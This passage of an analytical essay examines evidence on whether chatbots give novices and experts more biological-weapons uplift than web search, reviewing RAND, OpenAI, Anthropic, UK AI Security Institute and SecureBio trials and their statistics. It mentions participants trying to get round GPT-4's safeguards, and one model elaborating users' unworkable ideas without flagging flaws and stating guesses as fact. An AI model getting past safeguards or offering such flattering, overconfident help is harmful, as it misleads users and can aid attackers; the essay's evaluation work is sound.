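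O'Brien and colleagues support the sceptics on one point in a footnote, writing that a model that has to rely on a search tool probably offers "limited uplift", because people could use the search tool themselves. This is true of their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a problem that needs five papers, or for someone who does not know which papers to look for.

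Filtering by document can also miss relevant passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless test case, concludes that models can learn a capability from short passages inside longer documents, so removing all those documents would discard a lot of unrelated text. A person searching for the subject would have little reason to open some of them, but a model is trained on them all.

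### Follow-up questions and unasked answers

A chatbot can use what the user said earlier in the conversation. The woman with the houseplants could ask "What about the one in the bathroom?" and get an answer that took account of the move, the softener and the browning leaves. The same question would be useless as a search query. Follow-up questions are the main way a chatbot helps people apply general information to their own case, because they can report what happened when they tried the advice and ask what to do next.

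Chatbots also often give people more information than they ask for. Developers train them on human explanations and then reward answers that people find helpful, and a good explanation covers the next difficulty before the reader reaches it. This matters most at the first step, where the user does not know that a fact is relevant and so cannot ask for it. The microbiologist David Relman has described a chatbot giving such unrequested information about biology.

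But a chat window can also narrow what people find. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Some participants had menus and a search box, some had only a chatbot that drew on the same catalogue, and some had a mixture. The chatbot-only group took 26% longer than the others and valued the events they chose less. Without a menu showing what was available, people asked for the kinds of event they already had in mind, including some that the catalogue did not contain, and then tended to pick from the top of the list. Newer models did not help. People who were looking for a particular artist, venue or team did no worse with the chatbot.

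Choosing a night out is not much like diagnosing a fault, and this chatbot could only suggest listings. Still, the result qualifies the claim that chatbots can answer questions the user did not ask. Someone who describes her problem may learn of a cause she had not considered, but if she asks only for a product or method she already has in mind, she may get exactly that. The participants in Gopal and colleagues' exercise ran into the same limit.

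### How small gains multiply

A modest improvement at each step can add up to a large improvement overall. Suppose that a task has six steps, that a person must get every one of them right, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. With a search engine, she has a 70% chance at each step. Her chance of completing the task is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

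If a chatbot raises her chance at each step to 90%, her chance of finishing all six steps becomes 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Increasing her chance at each step by a factor of less than 1.3 therefore makes her about 4.5 times as likely to finish.

Now suppose that one of the six steps is manual, beginners succeed at it only 20% of the time, and the chatbot does not help with it. The chance of completing all six steps is then 0.7⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.034 with the search engine and 0.9⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.118 with the chatbot.

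| Invented task | Search engine | Chatbot | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps that the chatbot helps with | 12% | 53% | 4.5 | 41 points |
| Five such steps and one manual step | 3% | 12% | 3.5 | 8 points |

The manual step barely reduces the relative uplift, but it keeps success rare. In the second row, the chatbot more than triples the success rate, yet almost nine in ten people with a chatbot still fail, so either side of the dispute could cite that row. A trial about the size of the one by Hong and colleagues would detect such an effect only about half the time.

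This calculation is weakest in assuming that the steps are independent, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. In the extreme case, 70% of people could do every step with a search engine and the other 30% could do none, so 70% would finish. If the chatbot raised that share to 90%, only 1.3 times as many people would finish, instead of 4.5 times. Real groups fall between this case and full independence. Multiplying is still correct if each percentage refers only to people who got all the earlier steps right. Those people are usually more capable than average, so multiplying percentages from the whole group will underestimate how many finish.

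People can also retry a failed step. If everyone notices each failure and gets one more attempt, with the same chance as before, success per step rises from 70% to 91% in one group and from 90% to 99% in the other. Overall success rates become 57% and 94%, a ratio of about 1.7. Second chances raise success in both groups and shrink the relative gap between them, but they only help people who notice their mistakes.

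A chatbot might also make people worse at one step, judging the information, because a fluent answer may discourage them from checking it. In the six-step example, though, their chance of judging correctly would have to fall from 70% to about 20% to cancel the gains on the other five steps.

### Search and chat compared on ordinary questions

The percentages in that example are invented, but several teams have randomly assigned people to answer harmless questions with either a chatbot or a conventional search engine. The people using chatbots were usually faster and, on most questions, about as accurate.

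*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 90 people made five decisions about which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. People using a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision, and people using a search engine took 3.4. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four decisions, at 95% for the chatbot group and 92% for the search group. The researchers had chosen the fifth because the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars. On that decision, 47% of the chatbot group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

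Nobody who got the wrong figure looked it up again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. In the invented example, the chatbot would have to make people much worse at judging information to cancel its other benefits, and something close to that happened on this one question. Presentation was part of the problem. In a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the tool highlighted doubtful numbers in colour, and the share of people who got the difficult question right rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%.

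*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller saving of time. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, had 1,147 people research political topics such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot and the others on the internet without AI. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot group spent about 18 minutes and the internet group about 20. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) likewise found that Americans researching crime rates and vaccine safety learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, though ChatGPT users understood the material somewhat better.

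In an experiment, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a traditional digital guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures and others a chatbot with access to the official voter guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Since both groups had a guide to the same measures, the advantage probably came from how people got the information rather than from better information.

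*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, Ross and Russell, 2025) compared how well 97 adults in Australia answered questions about finding health services using either Google or Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, 68% with Copilot and 66% with Google, but results differed by task. Copilot users were more likely to correctly name the service through which an older person applies for care (84% against 58%). They also listed more of the conditions for receiving a travel allowance, 4.7 out of 6 on average against 3.4. The travel allowance result may overstate Copilot's advantage, because the researchers did not deduct marks for wrong information and Copilot users wrote longer answers. Google users did somewhat better on exact details, such as a telephone number or the address of a nearby clinic, though those differences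 could be due to chance.

Most of the chatbots in these comparisons are old. The car experiment used a model from 2022. Simmich and colleagues used a free version of Copilot in late 2024 because they could not pay for 97 subscriptions, although every paid service they had tested was substantially more accurate. Current chatbots would probably do better on questions about telephone numbers and cargo space.

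The questions were also unusually favorable to search engines. The car buyers knew they needed cargo space and length, and the political researchers had named topics and specific claims to check. When an experimenter has already told people what to look for, the first two of the six steps, where a search engine helps least, are mostly done. The question about care for older people left participants to find out which service they needed, and it produced one of the chatbot's clearest advantages in the study. Someone planning an unfamiliar project also has to work out what they need to know.

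## Do people write better biological plans with a chatbot than with the internet?

Several teams have asked people to write a biological attack plan or a laboratory protocol, given some of them a chatbot, and had experts grade the results. The first two trials, published in early 2024, found no statistically significant gain from the chatbot. In most results since 2025, chatbot users have scored higher than people who had only the internet, by a factor of up to two and a half, but graders have usually still found mistakes that would make the plans fail.

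### The two trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which teams of three played attackers. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and another chatbot labelled LLM B. The researchers did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The researchers planned for each of these twelve teams to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models, so they were not teams of novices.

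Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), argued over their differences for two days, and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. For example, one chatbot team scored 4.50 for operations and only 1.25 for biology. Its combined score was √(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37, whereas a simple average would have been 2.88.

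The internet teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The twelve published scores give a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the chatbots' effect, so the data are compatible with an improvement of more than a fifth over the internet average. A trial this small had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if that gain was about 1.4 points (40%) or more.

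The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Two extra teams with chatbots but little experience of biology or language models scored only 2.12 and 1.25. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so it's unclear whether the chatbots helped them. Another extra team, whose members were highly experienced with language models, got the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and interviews that this team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers.

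In a second trial, described in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other fifty had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours, though most finished in about three. The experts who graded the answers did not know who had used the chatbot.

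GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Average completeness scores, also out of 10, rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. People with GPT-4 were no faster. None of the differences passed OpenAI's test of statistical significance, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The completeness scores may partly reflect how much people wrote. OpenAI pointed out that a chatbot produces long answers full of relevant details, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. Graders can only mark what people write down, so any trial of written plans could make a chatbot look more useful than it was.

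### What refusals did to the results

LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so the teams that had it went back to searching the web and worked much as the internet teams did. Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why the scores were so similar. To that extent, the trial measured how well the model's safeguards worked, and the model may have contained relevant information that it didn't provide.

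But refusals cannot explain the whole result. LLM B was much more willing to answer, yet the teams using it scored 0.56 points lower than the internet teams, a gap that could be due to chance. Its answers came in small pieces and needed checking, which took time. One team said it had got the information it needed from LLM B, but it received the lowest score of the twelve main teams.

In the other trial, OpenAI gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards. Neither version could search the web.

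A trial with safeguards on estimates what the public product adds for someone who cannot get past them. Most of the later company trials removed the safeguards, so they estimate what the model could add for someone who can get past them. Their results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would get, just as LLM A's results are weak evidence of what the model knew.

### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

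Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure for each task and each group. With five tasks and two groups, that makes ten tests for accuracy alone, which would lower the threshold to 0.005. Counting all five measures makes fifty tests, which would lower it to 0.001.

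In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have run that test. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, which was whether a chatbot makes people more accurate.

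He is largely right. The five tasks were parts of one question, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together. It also suits this study's purpose badly, because it reduces false alarms by making real dangers easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm. However, OpenAI tested only for gains from the chatbot and not for losses, which made a gain easier to detect.

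Marcus also made two weaker arguments. The first was that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the chatbot group happened to contain a few more strong biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. The second was that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a risk ratio of 4, but if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scores would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

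An unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped biologists a little with these tasks, by less than one point on a ten-point scale. Marcus sensibly asked for the study to be repeated with more experts and a single statistical test announced in advance.

The scoring may also have understated how much the chatbot helped. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, and so could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. This rule is realistic, because a missed step can ruin everything that follows, but it also means a chatbot could teach someone most of a procedure without raising their score.

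### Clearer gains in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic reported much larger differences in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

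The internet group averaged 25% of the available marks. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet score. Every participant made at least one error that graders classed as critical. Anthropic later said the results showed that AI could plausibly help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does. It presented them as an update to the RAND trial, which had used models almost two years older.

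It is hard to tell how precise the 2.53 ratio is, because Anthropic gives the two scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining in that passage what the ± means. If it is the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed from one another, the true ratio probably lies between about 1.7 and 3.7. If it is the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the average, the range runs from just below 1 to about 8. The standard deviation is more plausible, because people's scores on a task like this usually vary by at least that much.

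The British government's AI Security Institute also reported a gain in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with leading AI models as for a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This odds ratio overstates how many times more likely the chatbot group was to succeed, by an amount that depends on the success rates, which the institute did not give with it. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the chatbot group did, or 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group did, about 82% of the chatbot group would have, or 1.6 times the rate.

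The UK AI Security Institute also did not give the number of participants, the models or the time allowed with this result. The narrow interval suggests a large trial. If it is the usual 95% interval and every protocol counts as independent, a simple calculation shows that each group must have produced at least 130 or so protocols. That would make the trial far larger than Anthropic's, although there could be fewer participants than protocols if each person wrote several.

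The UK AI Security Institute graded protocols written by AI models on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing. It also checked some of these protocols in a laboratory. If it graded the human participants the same way, "feasible" would mean that nothing essential was missing, which is a stricter standard than earning most of the marks.

### Trials with trained biologists

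Biologists with doctorates should need less help than novices, because they already know the vocabulary and can usually tell a good paper from a bad one.

One small study found no benefit. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, who had worked on both of the 2023 chatbot exercises that lacked an internet arm, asked biologists with graduate training to predict the effects of a hypothetical organism unfamiliar to them. Those with a chatbot did slightly worse than the internet baseline, though the difference could easily be chance. The chatbot's false statements misled several of them. Esvelt was testing whether people could foresee a danger that few scientists had written about, so the chatbot had little public text to retrieve or combine.

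For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme. Ten people with the chatbot scored an average of 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the average of eleven people with the internet alone (implying an average of about 0.34 for the internet group). The chatbot users' protocols contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18.

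Both groups had four days. In an earlier round, with Claude Opus 4, both had two days, and the chatbot users scored 1.82 times as much as the internet group. The reported figures imply that the internet group scored about 0.27 then, and Anthropic attributes the rise to 0.34 to the extra time. Because the internet group's score depends on the deadline, the ratio of 1.97 shouldn't be treated as a property of the model. An attacker might have months, and nobody has shown what the ratio would be with that much time.

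In 2026 Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were again PhD-level biologists with no experience of biological weapons or defence, and each had 16 hours of working time. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and only six had the internet alone. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic does not say that it removed the safeguards from Opus 4.6, so refusals may explain part of the gap between the two models.

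The system card shows the mean scores only in a chart. Second-hand accounts put them at 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7. One account instead gives 0.27 for the internet group, which would make the ratio 2.4.

The expert trials are the most direct evidence against the claim that people would have found the information anyway. Anthropic notes that the task concerned a known, published protocol. The biologists in the internet arm could in principle have found everything they needed, and they had the training to understand it. Yet in the Opus 4.5 trial they earned only about a third of the marks, while similar people with a chatbot earned two thirds.

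In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

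Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation but cannot establish it, because every team had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if all the teams were equally good. The 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not the time any team took, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave a considerable saving.

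### Do trained people gain more?

OpenAI declined to draw firm conclusions from comparing biologists with students in its trial of GPT-4, though the trial is the usual source for the idea that experts gain more than beginners. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but only the biologists had the version that never refused. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

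Anthropic's results point the other way. It tested each of two models on two tasks. People it treats as stand-ins for non-experts wrote the plan for acquiring a weapon, and trained biologists wrote the virus protocol. The table gives the chatbot group's score divided by the internet group's, using results from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Acquisition plan, non-experts | Virus protocol, PhD-level biologists |
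|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 1.97 |

In the tests of Claude Opus 4, non-experts and biologists both had two days, and the groups with only the internet scored almost the same, at 25% and about 27% respectively. With the model, non-experts scored 38 percentage points higher and biologists about 22 points higher. This is not a proper comparison either, because the tasks and marking schemes were different, but non-experts gained more than biologists with both of the models that Anthropic tested on both tasks.

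Several experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview also told Anthropic, independently, that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this may partly be an illusion, because people find it harder to notice a chatbot's errors in subjects they don't know. The same illusion could affect any trial in which participants rate how much a chatbot helped them.

Novices can gain a lot from a model and still do much worse than experts. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that experts working with the model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Ten PhD-level biologists without experience of weapons or defence spent up to 16 hours each on a similar task, and none produced a plan that the graders judged both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. In its chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that non-experts did significantly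 better with the model than with the internet alone, but that the model could do more for users who knew more.

Chatbots probably raise novices' scores more than those of trained people, but trained people probably still write better plans. No published planning trial has given novices and experts the same model, task and deadline and compared each group with its own internet-only control group.

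### Why a better plan may still fail

Someone could earn 63% of the marks and still have no chance of success, because a marking scheme adds up points, while a biological procedure works only if every essential part is right. In the RAND trial, no plan from the twelve main teams reached the range graders labelled "satisfactory", with or without a chatbot. The later protocols scored better, but each still had several fatal mistakes.

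The marking scheme in the Mythos Preview trial had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The best protocol had two critical failures. The Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6. If every critical failure is equally likely and independent of the others, they had a probability of about 0.63 of avoiding each one, and 0.63¹⁸, or roughly 0.03%, of avoiding all 18. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which gives about a 0.7% chance of avoiding them all. Under these assumptions, reducing the average number of failures by only about a third makes a protocol with no critical failures more than 25 times as likely, though still very rare.

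Some mistakes are much more common than others. If everyone makes the same mistake, nobody succeeds, however much the average score improves. Once people learn to avoid it, success could rise suddenly after years of steadily improving scores. The average score is therefore a poor predictor of when plans will start to work, and the best plan may be more informative than the typical one.

None of these ratios measures how much more likely an attack is to succeed. Amodei's estimate that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success may be based on the ratio of 2.53 from the planning trial. If so, he treated a ratio of scores as a ratio of success rates, and nobody in that trial succeeded by the graders' standard.

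Some of the failures come from the chatbot itself. Graders of the Mythos Preview plans found that the model often developed users' unworkable ideas in detail without pointing out the flaws. Anthropic also reports that the model tended to propose complicated designs rather than simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Such a plan can earn marks for completeness because it is long and detailed, even if it depends on a mistake in its first paragraph.

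Still, a failed plan does not rule out danger, because the trials ended when participants handed in their first finished version. A determined group could check the plan with someone more knowledgeable, find some of the mistakes by trying it, and revise. Even a perfect score would not show that a group could carry out its plan. Anthropic emphasises that a large gap would remain between a flawless protocol and carrying it out, since the procedure is difficult even for experts.

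### When companies test their own models

Most of the results since 2025 come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety work, lists a trial for Anthropic in July 2025 and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial eighteen months earlier, so the list presumably covered only tests of more recent models. Companies that publish no trials give outsiders nothing to compare Claude with, so this record doesn't show that Claude is unusually dangerous.

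Other companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of that model's system card, that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests without giving their results. He praised Anthropic for publishing about 150 pages, but found several cases where it had also left out results.

Walsh warned in 2024 that people would suspect a conflict of interest whenever companies paid for studies of their own models. An AI company has a reason to want a reassuring result. Anthropic published results that were bad for its products, and it had Deloitte do much of the design and grading. But Anthropic still decides which trials to run, how many people to recruit and what to publish.

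Small choices of this kind can make results hard to compare. Anthropic changed the deadline between its trials of Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, though it disclosed the changes. The average number of critical failures with Opus 4.5 is 5.8 in that model's system card but 5.6 in the Mythos Preview card, whose account of the trial doesn't explain the difference. The difference is too small to matter, but with the individual scores, readers could have traced its source.

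*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review from September 2026, examined Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of a later model. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but objected that this conclusion rested largely on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers, such as acting without human control, but had disclosed no independent check of the chemical and biological results.

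OpenAI reasonably withheld its tasks and most of its marking scheme because they could help an attacker. That risk does not apply to the number of participants, their training, their individual scores, the meaning of a ± sign or the success rate in each group. Publishing those details would let readers work out how large and how certain the gains are.

Moving the trials out of the companies would not solve the problem by itself. As Walsh pointed out, a university or non-profit can avoid the conflict of interest but may be unable to get a model without its safeguards, and the model could then refuse requests, as in RAND's trial. The UK AI Security Institute has no product to sell and works with companies to test models before release, but it published its most striking planning result, the odds ratio of 4.7, in a single sentence.

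## Do chatbots help novices answer questions that a web search does not?

Experts who grade biological plans may disagree or favor longer plans. Questions with fixed answers avoid both problems, and researchers can ask each person dozens of them. In the main study of this kind, by Zhang and colleagues, novices with chatbots answered a little over 17% of hard biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Chatbots clearly helped with these questions, but it is harder to say how often they would help with others, because the best-known set of questions in the study excluded any that non-experts had answered by searching the web.

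### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio introduced this test in 2025 to measure how well AI models could help with practical virology. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares this to a doctoral student who tries a quick search, finds it doesn't help, and then shows colleagues a picture of her cells and asks for advice. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

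Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed the ones they could answer.

In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

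SecureBio also tested expert virologists on questions matched to their specialisms. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22.1%. The strict scoring is probably part of the reason the average was so low. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six statements in a question right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected.

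OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published its test, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. SecureBio's explanation is that training brings together the advice of hundreds of specialists, which is scattered through papers, patents and online forums. If so, the sceptics are right that the knowledge was public, but no reader could have collected it in an afternoon. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because the test does not trace where a model's answers come from.

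In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A month later, the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, which it did not name. Scores in this range are becoming harder to interpret. SecureBio had already found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and a model that answers correctly will lose marks wherever the key is wrong.

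### Fifty-seven novices

A model's own test score doesn't show what a novice can do with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues studied this with two groups of people and eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between questions with chatbot access and questions without it, so each person's answers under the two conditions could be compared. Another 47 people, with backgrounds in science or engineering and some programming experience, worked on longer tasks. Each usually did one task, either with chatbots throughout or without them.

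The chatbot arm could use several models at once, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also had Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report. The internet arm could use any ordinary source, but had to search Google through its "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The researchers logged all use of the study's own chatbots but could not rule out that people in the internet arm used other chatbots.

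The 13-hour time limit often mentioned in accounts of the study applied to a single virology task. Four of the eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, allowed 90 minutes per question. The others allowed four to six hours.

The chatbot arm did better on seven of the eight sets. Across all eight, the odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the chatbot arm's accuracy was about 3.4 times the internet arm's. If the internet arm's accuracy was 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% in the chatbot arm, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the internet arm's.

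These estimates cover the whole study, but scores on individual question sets varied widely. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in three of the sets. SecureBio modelled its human pathogen and molecular biology tests on the virology test.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with chatbots | Experts without chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
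| Human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular biology | below 0.253 (shown only in a chart) | 0.253 | 0.325 |

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gaps look larger than the differences in knowledge behind them. If every virology question had six statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 0.051 would mean judging about 61% of statements correctly, and a score of 0.277 would mean about 81%. Guessing would get 50%. The chatbot arm's score is 5.4 times as high, but its accuracy on individual statements would be only about 1.3 times as high. The strict score may still be more realistic, since a single wrong detail can ruin an experiment. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes it would take to turn each answer into the right one. On all three tests, the chatbot arm's answers were closer at every half-hourly check.

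### Was the search engine set up to fail?

SecureBio removed the virology questions that non-experts could answer by searching, so non-experts with a search engine were bound to do badly on the rest. This is sensible in a test for AI models, because a question anyone can look up is a poor measure of expertise. But when researchers use the same questions to compare chatbots with search, the selection favours chatbots. A chatbot's advantage on these questions would be real, but it would not show how often a novice needs a chatbot because a search has failed.

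The virology result therefore shows that a chatbot often helps novices with some practical questions that they cannot answer with a search engine. It cannot show what share of the questions in a real project are of this kind. The chatbot group also did better on question sets that SecureBio did not write, so the selection of virology questions cannot explain the whole advantage.

Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, which allows a partial check of whether the internet arm was only slower and would have caught up eventually. On most sets, the chatbot arm's scores rose as people kept working, while the internet arm's scores hardly moved. Extra time evidently did little to help people who did not know what to look for. However, they may not have tried very hard, because most of those answering the written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers,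 and they could stop once they had made no real progress since the previous check.

### Did novices really beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with chatbots scored higher than the experts on three of them. The experts had no more than 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Nobody knows how the experts would have done with 90 minutes or with chatbots.

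The margin on the virology test is also small. The researchers assigned two people to each of 60 virology questions. Even if both had always been in the chatbot arm, there would be only 120 answers, and the 95% interval around the novices' 0.277 would run from about 0.20 to 0.36, which includes the experts' 0.222. It is therefore safer to say that the novices did about as well as experts working quickly than that they did better than experts, though even that is remarkable for people with degrees in film and English. The gap between novices with and without chatbots is much too large to attribute to sampling error.

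The models often did better still when they took the tests without a human user.

### The task that came with the key paper

The exception among the eight sets was the longest task, a virology design exercise done entirely on a computer. Participants had two hours to study a published paper describing the method the exercise depended on, followed by six parts. People with only the internet averaged 0.582 and people with chatbots averaged 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups tied on the first part. The chatbot group did better on the fourth, and the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth.

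Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper explains the difference, because participants had to read it instead of searching for literature. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, also says that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of having a chatbot. One person in the internet arm wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary here than on tasks with more information to find.

This result is what one would expect if much of a chatbot's value lies in finding the right source. There are six steps between a published fact and its use, and the paper covered the first three for everyone, which are realising that the information matters, knowing what to search for, and finding it. Participants still had to combine what they read and apply it to the problem. Chatbots are supposed to help with those steps too, but the chatbot arm did no better at them. Taken at face value, the result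 supports the view that chatbots are good at finding information, but not the view that they are good at helping people apply it.

There are several reasons not to take this result at face value. The participants had the paper but the models did not, so a chatbot might have based its advice on another source, leaving the user to reconcile that advice with the paper. When the researchers ran models on the task without a human user, the models could search the web and consistently found suitable literature. Among the participants' tools, Zhang and colleagues describe only Deep Research as having internet access, and it was limited to one request an hour.

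Two of the four models also refused most or all of the prompts in the runs without a human user. If they refused participants too, the chatbot arm had less help than its name implies, much like the RAND teams whose chatbot kept refusing to answer.

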